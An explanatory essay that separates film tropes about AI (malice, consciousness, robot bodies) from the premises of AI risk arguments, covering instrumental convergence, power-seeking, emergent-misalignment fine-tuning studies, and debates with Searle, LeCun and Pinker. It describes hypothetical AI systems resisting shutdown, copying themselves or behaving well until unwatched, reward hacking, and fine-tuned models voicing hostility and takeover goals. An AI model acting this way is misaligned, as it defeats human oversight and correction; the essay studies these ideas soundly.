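# Telling objections to science-fiction tropes apart from objections to AI risk arguments

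## What do AI risk arguments claim, and how do they differ from the films?

AI risk arguments claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity, either by killing everyone or by permanently taking away human control of the future. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed these arguments since the 2000s in books, reports and journal papers. Novelists and film-makers took up the subject earlier and established tropes such as the hateful machine, the computer that becomes conscious and the robot army. Most people encounter the stories before the arguments, and much of the criticism meant for the arguments actually applies to the stories.

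A trope objection denies only a feature that the argument under discussion does not use. For example, an invented critic might write, "A machine has no feelings, so it cannot hate us, and the idea that AI will wipe us out is a fantasy." A premise objection, if correct, makes at least one premise of the argument false or less likely. A second invented critic might write, "An AI system can be very useful while pursuing only its current task. Nobody needs to build one with long-term goals, and without them it has little reason to seize anything."

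### The basic terms

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the arguments for philosophers, gives the example of a system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The system doesn't value money for its own sake, but money would pay for research assistants, or for computers to search through possible proofs, so getting money could become an instrumental goal.

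AI risk arguments rely heavily on two theses about goals, and Bostrom (2012) gave both their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, with no moral component. A system could be brilliant in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. If the thesis is true, we can't conclude that a system is well-meaning just because it is very intelligent. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that AI systems will have bad goals, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to instil in practice.

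Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that, in Bostrom's words, "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had called tendencies of this kind "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file taxes.

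Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users want it to have. It differs from incompetence, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates with a system that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers intended, but loses it by misjudging a share price. A misaligned system may be very good at pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this happens in reinforcement learning, in which a training process scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to score higher. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the designers want. For example, a system that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In other cases the score is a good measure, but the system learns a habit that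 is useful only under training conditions. One system learned to gather shields against monsters and kept gathering them where there were no monsters, though neither it nor the boat-racing system acted out of ill will.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about outcomes, including by avoiding shutdown. Misaligned systems do not always seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that should send electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. The system is misaligned and may be very harmful, but its operators can step in and fix it. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its deliveries to the favoured town, or resisted when the operators tried to take it off the grid. Disempowerment, the most extreme outcome feared, is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

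### The six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. All six concern the years up to 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the argument with a label for each premise, then disputes its reliance on instrumental convergence.

1. Possibility: it becomes technically and financially feasible to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals.
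2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans, with large effects.
5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

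In the first premise, Carlsmith uses "powerful" for systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make plans using a model of the world, and they have what he calls strategic awareness, which means the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. In 2021 he thought that existing systems lacked some or all of these properties. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a model that covered only the game. By late 2026, AI agents, alone or in large teams, often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. That does not prove Possibility in Carlsmith's full sense, but a critic who rejects the first two premises because AI "only completes text" is judging them by the systems of five years ago.

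In Carlsmith's original, each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The probability of the whole is then a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × … × P(6 given 1–5)

Carlsmith's estimates multiplied out to about 5% in 2021, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He says the individual numbers are rough, but splitting the argument into factors still helps to test objections, because we can check whether an objection changes any of them. If a critic persuaded Carlsmith that Power-Seeking is half as likely as he thought, given the three premises before it, and nothing else changed, the total would halve. If someone proved that no machine can hate, none of the six factors would change.

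The remark about long-term goals does affect how likely these premises are, and it has serious defenders. Grace (2022), a researcher who takes the risk seriously, observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument, that an agent has reason to remake the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time raising money for better chess later. If useful AI systems are mostly like that player, Power-Seeking becomes less likely, and so does Alignment Difficulty, since developers would have an easy way to make safe systems.

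Carlsmith partly agrees, since he counts systems that plan for the long term as the most clearly dangerous kind. But his definition of the systems at issue does not require long-term goals, so the remark cannot refute his argument by definition alone. He replies that people will want systems with long-term goals because they want to automate long projects, such as running a company, and that training on tasks with many steps may produce such goals whether or not anyone asked for them. Both replies are somewhat more pressing than they were in 2021 because systems now do work that stretches over days, though a system can finish a long task without caring about anything beyond it. The disagreement is about what training and markets will produce.

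### Where the tropes stand

In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute says that newspaper stories about AI tend to combine three misconceptions, which concern consciousness, evil and robots. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it has an interest in dispelling them, but anyone can check whether they are misconceptions by comparing them with the six premises, as the table does for five tropes. Several of the film examples come from *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger skluug.

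| Trope | Where it appears in fiction | Does any of the six premises use it? | Premise it is most easily confused with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malice | AM, the computer in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which loathes humans | No | Alignment Difficulty: a system can have the wrong goals and wish nobody harm |
| Consciousness | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which says it is afraid as an astronaut disconnects it | No | Possibility: strategic awareness is a good model of one's situation, with or without an inner life |
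| A drive to dominate | *The Matrix*, in which machines rule over captive humans | No; power figures as a means | Power-Seeking: an agent can seek power without prizing it |
| Robot bodies | The cyborg assassin in *The Terminator* | No | Disempowerment: software may act through networks, money and people |
| Sudden awakening | Skynet in *Terminator 2*, which becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning | No | Disempowerment: a fast rise in ability would leave people less time to correct mistakes |

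The last column matters most in practice, because a critic's wording often fits both the trope and the premise beside it. "Computers don't just wake up one day" is an objection to the trope if the critic means that computers won't suddenly become self-aware. It is an objection to Disempowerment if the critic means that AI abilities will grow slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them.

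Whether an objection targets a trope or a premise can also depend on the version of the argument. Carlsmith does not treat a sudden leap in ability as essential, but the version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes an intelligence explosion, in which a system that can improve itself becomes better at improving itself and so pulls far ahead of humans in a short time. A critic who denies that this can happen is objecting to a premise of that version. The same criticism would not defeat Carlsmith's version, though it might lower his estimate for Disempowerment. Objections are therefore harder to classify when critics don't name the argument they are addressing.

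Some critics are objecting to a different argument. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse by people as a separate path to extinction, and Bales and colleagues set both aside, because the danger in these cases does not come from the system's goals. Swoboda and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. A critic who doubts that AI adds much to what someone planning a poisoning could learn from a library has a premise objection to the argument from misuse, but does not dispute any of Carlsmith's six premises. Proof that AI systems will never seek power would not address the risk of misuse either. In another argument, based on natural selection, competition among AI systems favours the ones that spread and hold on to influence, whatever their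 designers intended.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to write at length about AI catastrophe, criticized the habit of counting a likeness to films for or against AI risk arguments. His October 2007 essay appears on the site Read the Sequences as *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He writes that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy is to treat events in a story as though they had happened. For example, someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", and someone else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Nobody believes the film is real, but it is still used as a precedent. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake in a discussion of whether brain implants would raise intelligence. He defended a character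 in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

Fiction misleads partly because of how its material is selected. MinibearRex (2011), introducing a rerun of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a summary of this point: writers invent and choose material to serve the fiction, so stories are an unrepresentative sample of anything real. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who noted that films rarely show humanity simply going extinct without warning. Such an event would be dull to watch, even if it were likely.

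A storyteller also has to choose specific details, such as which weapon the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit ignorance. Yudkowsky measures this specificity in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle one even yes-or-no question. If a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to pick out, it is one of 2^100 equally detailed possibilities, and narrowing the field to four would take 98 bits of evidence. Someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped nearly all of that work. The question also leads people to picture robot armies and a long war, and the conversation drifts towards who would win.

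Both sides can commit the fallacy, critics by dismissing Power-Seeking because it sounds like a film, and proponents by offering the film as a warning of what happens. A film's likeness to a claim is evidence for the claim only if the film would have been less likely to exist had the claim been false. The writers of *The Terminator* could not have known in 1984 what AI systems would do decades later. They would presumably have written the same script whether or not the claim was true, so the likeness doesn't make the claim more or less probable.

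The journalist Kelsey Piper and other proponents of AI risk arguments have said that real concerns differ from *Terminator* because the film's machines hate humanity. skluug points out that in the films, Skynet decides that people are a threat and fights back when they try to pull the plug. Its motive is self-preservation, which is close to the textbook case of instrumental convergence. skluug concludes that advocates should embrace the comparison, since the stories and the arguments share the idea that machines may become more powerful than people without having the same goals. That may be sound advice on publicity, but it gives no reason to believe any of the six premises, because the shared idea needs evidence that doesn't depend on the films.

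## Do the arguments need machines that are evil, embodied or conscious?

The three misconceptions on the Future of Life Institute's list concern evil, robots and consciousness, and critics have cited AI's lack of each as a reason not to worry about it. We can test each dismissal by assuming that AI lacks the feature and checking whether this makes any of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument less likely. In all three cases, the premises remain about as likely as before. But each dismissal is closely related to a more serious objection, and sometimes the same critic makes both.

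### Malice

The roboticist Rodney Brooks dismissed fears about AI in a blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). According to the reply, Brooks thinks AI will remain a tool because engineers will be unable for centuries to make one human-like enough to be "malevolent" or "intentionally evil to us".

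Even if Brooks is right about malevolence, Possibility and Incentives are unaffected, because they concern what AI systems will be able to do and why people will pay for them. Alignment Difficulty requires only that a system's goals differ from the intended ones, and Power-Seeking requires only that power would help the system achieve its goals. Disempowerment and Catastrophe describe an outcome that is no better for humanity if nobody hates us. Hatred could be another motive for seeking power, but the case for Power-Seeking doesn't depend on it.

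The argument relies on indifference. In a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained that if a system chooses values for n variables to maximise an objective that depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program might control a delivery van's speed, route and distance from cyclists, but be scored only on arrival time. Because its designers left the distance from cyclists out of the score, and passing closer saves a second or two, the best-scoring plan leaves almost no gap, even though the program has no hostility towards cyclists.

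MIRI also gives the real example of Knight Capital, a firm whose defective trading algorithms made millions of automated decisions in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The algorithms clearly weren't malicious. But the episode isn't evidence for Power-Seeking, because buggy trading code doesn't resist attempts to stop it.

The argument from misuse depends on the fact that people can be malicious. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) goes further and treats the deliberate design of a malevolent AI as the best argument against skeptics, on the grounds that nothing could be done about someone determined to build one. That seems too strong, because the argument shows that some AI systems may be dangerous, but not that they would overpower everyone else, including everyone else's AI. A critic could also raise an objection from Yampolskiy's own list of skeptical objections,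 that malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans.

Brooks also objected to a premise. He wrote that with spectacular luck we might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, which, if true, would make Possibility much less likely by 2070. Kaj Sotala found it odd that Brooks made such a confident forecast after citing Sotala's study of 95 past AI forecasts to show that everyone is guessing. It is hard to say what a lizard's intentionality amounts to, but if Brooks meant general ability, the AI agents of 2026 have already exceeded his forecast.

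The argument doesn't need machines that hate people, so a better objection is about how indifferent to people they must be. Almost any system will be slightly misaligned. Thorstad gives the example of one that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea, and nobody fears that system. For the argument to reach Disempowerment, he argues, a system must care so little about people that it would permanently take away their control to achieve its goals. Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it rejected the plan for the right moral reasons. In his view, systems trained on vast amounts of human writing will understand that a stated goal comes with limits. If he is right, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking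 are both less likely than Carlsmith thought.

What a model says about tumours is weak evidence of what it would do with a laboratory. GPT-4o is also the model in which researchers first saw how easily such good answers can give way to bad ones.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Afterwards, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it also expressed a willingness to kill people and the goal of taking over the world. None of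 this was in the training data. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein give a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Insecure code didn't seem to be enough by itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes.

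Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. One prompt was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell in all four model families tested. This fits the pattern, since the two open models among them were also very large. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the hostility came late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, they could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

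Other remedies may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they told the model to write its answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like the training data. They also trained the model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Finally, they retested the educational version of the insecure code, which had looked harmless in the original study, and it produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from training.

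It is doubtful whether any of this is malice. Some researchers describe the change as a switch to an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such trend when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character. Presenting the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice rewritten as code, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

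The cause remains in dispute. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixtures of faults, so that rate doesn't measure how hostile a model is.

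These results refute one version of the malice dismissal, because a language model can produce hostile text that nobody asked for or put in its training data. They also weaken Thorstad's evidence, since a few thousand examples changed the answers of the model he questioned. They give limited support to Alignment Difficulty, because the researchers used bad data on purpose and early stopping often prevents the fault, though a developer who runs only the standard questions could miss the fault. They support Power-Seeking less, because a model that talks about taking over the world in answer to a question has not taken any step towards doing it.

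### Bodies

*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, satirizes AI's lack of a body. It describes an imaginary villain with a fiendish intellect, so frail that it cannot perform one physical action without a mechanical prosthesis or an accomplice. Yampolskiy lists the blunt form of this objection as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us", and separately lists the claim that we can always turn a machine off. Separating the two is useful because only the first is about a trope.

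Removing the robots barely weakens the six premises. Of the abilities that Carlsmith counts as conferring power, scientific research most obviously needs hands, but a system with money could hire a laboratory. Hacking, persuasion and strategy need only a connection to the outside world. Knight Capital lost its millions to software with no body, and human despots also do most of their work through other people. The villain in the New Atlantis essay does the same, using persuasion, bribery and blackmail. The essay's main complaint is that predictions of an AI apocalypse "overrate the power of raw intelligence". This is a premise objection to Disempowerment, and it would apply equally to an AI with a body.

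The serious claim about bodies is that AI systems depend on people for upkeep. They run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People mine the materials, make the chips, repair the power lines and replace the servers. So people could stop a dangerous system by cutting its power, and a system that killed everyone would soon break down.

The idea of switching off thinking machines is about as old as the worry about them. In a lecture, Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think better than we do. Turing supposed that we might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that we should still feel greatly humbled.

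If people can always switch a system off, they haven't lost control, and Disempowerment is false. The need for upkeep is mainly a reason to doubt a different outcome, that AI would kill everyone. A system that needs power stations needs people to run them, but those people don't have to be in charge, just as kings depended on farmers without taking orders from them. Workers who can refuse to work have some leverage, so their role has some bearing on Disempowerment too. But a humanity kept alive to maintain the servers could still have permanently lost control of its future.

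The standard reply to the objection that we could just switch the system off comes from instrumental convergence. As Swoboda and colleagues describe it, people who discover that a system is not doing what they meant will try to shut it down or change its goals, and the system has an instrumental reason to resist. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A system with far better strategic planning than ours would foresee these attempts and counter them.

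This reply assumes that shutdown would hinder the system's goal, which it may not do if the goal concerns only the next few minutes. It also assumes that the system knows about the switch and the people likely to use it, and that it has some way of stopping them, such as copying itself to computers they don't control or behaving well until they stop watching. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues describe, this ability comes from an intelligence explosion, so anyone who doubts the explosion also has reason to doubt the reply.

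Humans could also lose control of AI more slowly, without any system having to outwit its operators. If people come to rely on AI to run hospitals, payments and the electricity supply, switching it off would hurt them, and they may put off the decision until they can no longer make it. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) uses the power grid, the financial system and the internet as examples. MIRI warns against asking only whether we can construct a plausible story in which things go well, because we almost always can. It recommends that we instead "play the video forward" from the world as it is, without convenient miracles. This is fair advice, but it also applies to pessimists, whose stories of things going badly can contain convenient steps too.

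A critic can base a good objection on AI's dependence on people by focusing on the order of events. The critic can grant that a system able to run its own power stations and chip factories would be very hard to stop, but point out that developers will first build many weaker systems that depend on people completely. If misaligned systems tend to resist shutdown, some of these weaker ones will try to resist and fail, and their developers can then correct the training or stop. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of the popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine, is an objection of this kind. Such objections give a reason to think Disempowerment is less likely even if misaligned systems do seek power.

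This objection depends on failures being visible, and on people acting on them even when a competitor might not. It may also stop applying over time. Companies have strong incentives to automate maintenance, and the objection weakens with every job in the supply chain that no longer needs a person, so robots that can do an electrician's work matter more here than robot soldiers.

### Consciousness

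The philosopher John Searle made consciousness the centre of his case against Bostrom. His review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, together with a book by Luciano Floridi, appeared in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014 under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. What a computer computes depends on an observer. A machine that takes in 2 and 2 and puts out 4 has done a sum only because people interpret the output that way, as COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises the point. A person, by contrast, is conscious whatever anyone else thinks.
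2. Running a program is therefore not enough to make a machine conscious. Searle had argued for this since 1980 with the "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding any of them.
3. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs, desires or motivations.
4. A superintelligence that set out on its own to destroy us would need a real malicious motivation.
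5. So the prospect of superintelligent computers killing us, all by themselves, is "not a real danger".

The words "all by themselves" mean that Searle's objection covers only machines acting on their own. He does not deny the danger of misuse, since he finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human in sight. He also accepts that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess, where he doesn't care whether the computer is conscious. But he thinks consciousness matters for a machine that wants to destroy us, because the malice would have to be real.

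Philosophers still argue about computation and meaning. Pietarinen, for example, has defended Searle against Bringsjord's attempted refutation, partly on the ground that information needs minds to interpret signs. But even if computers are not conscious and have no real desires, it doesn't follow that they are harmless. Money depends on observers as much as computation does, since it exists only because people treat it as money, yet Knight Capital still lost money when its trading software malfunctioned.

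Searle is wrong to assume that AI must be malicious to be dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. An autopilot that flies into a mountain kills the passengers whether or not it has real beliefs about the mountain. Computers that drive cars already pose dangers to people, and computers that ran the whole world economy would pose greater ones.

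In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström calls whatever plays the part of a desire in such a duplicate a z-desire, with the z standing for zombie. A human can form the desire to wipe out humanity, so unless Searle takes back his admission, he must accept that her duplicate can form the matching z-desire and would act in the same way.

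Häggström gives a chess example for readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched. A chess program assigns values to positions and tunes the numbers behind those values by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may come to assign a high value to having both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. Even if we say that it has only a z-desire to put the rooks there, it still moves them there.

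Häggström answers Searle with the chess example, which shows that a program with no inner life can acquire an instrumental preference that nobody wrote into it. The example doesn't establish Power-Seeking, because it doesn't show that a z-desire for power is likely. A critic could also fairly point out that the program never tries to influence anything off the board.

Bostrom tried from the start to avoid relying on claims about consciousness. MIRI points out that his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious, and that he says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", Searle's term for thoughts that are really about something. Searle's review mentions neither passage. Carlsmith's premises don't mention consciousness.

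Consciousness would matter if planning required it. MIRI concedes that we can't rule out that an AI would need something like human consciousness to plan and to model other minds as well as we do. Someone who believed that an AI would need it, and that machines can never be conscious, would have a premise objection to Possibility. Searle can't make this objection, given what he admits about duplicates. It has also become harder for anyone to defend, because AI agents now plan and complete long software projects. Either those agents are conscious, or that much planning doesn't require consciousness and the critic has to find some further kind of planning that does.

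### Do AI systems have goals at all?

Häggström assumes in his reply that "desire", with or without the z, describes well what goes on in an AI system. One can doubt this for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Thorstad observes that many arguments for power-seeking assume that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising goals. He adds that this may not be obvious, and cites a 2025 paper by Adam Bales.

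One common defence of the assumption comes from decision theory. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each available action a a score,

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

and takes the action with the highest one. The sum runs over the possible states of the world s. Cr(s) is the probability that the agent gives to a state, and U(a, s) is how much it values the result of the action in that state. An agent whose preferences don't fit this pattern may be open to exploitation. Suppose someone prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. They will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple they started with, three pence poorer. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, the argument continues, and competent systems don't lose money like this, so advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

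Real institutions can be competent without having consistent preferences. A company board that votes by majority can have circular preferences of this kind even when each member's preferences are consistent, and companies survive it, perhaps because few people are in a position to exploit them. A more serious difficulty is that we learn almost nothing from the conclusion that a system maximises expected utility. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a system actually does and 0 to everything else, then any behaviour maximises expected utility, even that of a stone lying in a field. We can't predict from a "goal" in this sense whether a system would resist shutdown, so an argument for Power-Seeking needs evidence about which goals AI systems have and whether power would help achieve them.

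Defenders can answer that describing a system in terms of goals often helps us predict what it will do. If we say that a chess program is trying to win, we can predict that it will take a free queen in a position nobody has seen before. MIRI suggests that we could drop the word "goal" and speak only of the outcomes a system tends to produce. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, produced wins, and Kasparov's problem was the same under either description. Speaking of outcomes works for Deep Blue because the machine won from many positions and against many defences. We would need experiments to find out whether other systems do something similar.

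By this standard, the models in the emergent misalignment experiments don't appear to have hostile goals. A model with the final goal of harming people would still have that goal when the conversation wasn't about fish. Li and colleagues found that hostility fades with distance from the training data, which also looks more like a habit of response than an aim. By contrast, the agents that complete long software projects do appear to pursue a goal, since they run into errors, try other approaches and still deliver the program.

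Carlsmith's argument covers only systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals. A critic who says that no AI system will ever do this is denying Possibility, which is hard to defend given these agents. The critic could more easily accept that the agents pursue their current task but doubt that they have any goal beyond it. That is an objection to Power-Seeking, and neither the z-desires nor the chess programs show that this doubt is wrong.

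## Does denying a drive to dominate answer the argument?

Some critics accept that AI systems may pursue goals but doubt that those goals would include ruling over people. They argue that primates compete for rank because they evolved to, and that nobody needs to build that trait into a machine. The best-known statement of this view is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks.

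### LeCun and Zador's essay

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, and the goal comes from somewhere else.
2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Among our ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to gain social dominance, so we tend to assume that the two go together.
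3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. AI will therefore serve whatever goals we set for it, and is unlikely to take over by accident.

Proponents of AI risk arguments accept the first step, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used that thesis to argue that a highly intelligent machine need not be kind, while LeCun and Zador argue that it need not want to dominate. These claims are compatible, since both follow if intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it.

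The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Natural selection is one way to get a tendency to stay alive, but the argument works only if it is the only way. Birds evolved wings, but aeroplanes have them too, because wings are useful for flying. Instrumental convergence is the same point applied to self-preservation, and LeCun and Zador never discuss it. Even if they are right that no AI system will ever have a survival instinct or enjoy being in charge, all six of Carlsmith's premises remain about as likely as before, because his case for Power-Seeking rests on what power is useful for. The essay is therefore a trope objection up to this point.

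The fourth step does deny a premise. If "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it", and we can reliably set the goals we intend, then Alignment Difficulty is false. But LeCun and Zador offer almost no support for this. They cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, without explaining how engineers would build such a law into a machine. Asimov invented the law for his stories, many of which depend on his laws going wrong.

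LeCun and Zador also give examples from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Male elephants often fight for it, because only the strongest can mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence alone doesn't create a taste for power. But male elephants fight when winning brings them something, and an AI system with no taste for power could still seek power when it was useful.

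The claim that AI did not evolve is more relevant to the separate argument based on natural selection, but it answers that argument only partly, because the argument is about future selection. LeCun and Zador also take misuse seriously. They write that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, though they think the robots will stay under human command even in the worst case.

### Pinker's version

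The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the same argument earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He developed the point in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which *Popular Science* excerpted as *We're told to fear robots*. There he compares the fear of an AI takeover to a fear that jet planes, now that they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He adds that a designed intelligence could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

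The comparison with jets is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ability alone leads to conquest. It doesn't address instrumental convergence, because a jet has no goal that cattle would help it reach. Pinker did raise the right question in the 2015 essay when he asked whether an AI system would deliberately disable its safeguards, and then "Why would it want to?" He seems to have meant this rhetorically, since he went straight on to discuss alpha males, but instrumental convergence is an attempt to answer it.

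In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker distinguishes the "original sci-fi dystopia", in which computers seek domination, from a newer version in which they subjugate us by accident while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave them. He calls the newer version self-refuting for two reasons. It requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. It also requires an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

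Both reasons are premise objections to Alignment Difficulty, but the second conflicts with Pinker's own claim that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". An intelligent system will probably understand what we meant, but whether it acts on that understanding depends on its goals. A con artist often understands what the victim wants. Pinker could repair the objection by arguing that developers will train systems to act on what people mean, and that better understanding will make this training easier. This would bring him close to Thorstad's view of systems trained on human writing. The objection would then depend on evidence about training rather than on the definition of intelligence.

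### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook in September 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. The forum LessWrong has a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds opened with the case for instrumental convergence, using the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He said he had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

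Russell followed with a deliberately tiny version of his coffee example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell set this up as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of their results and the rewards. He wrote that the best plan in this model includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

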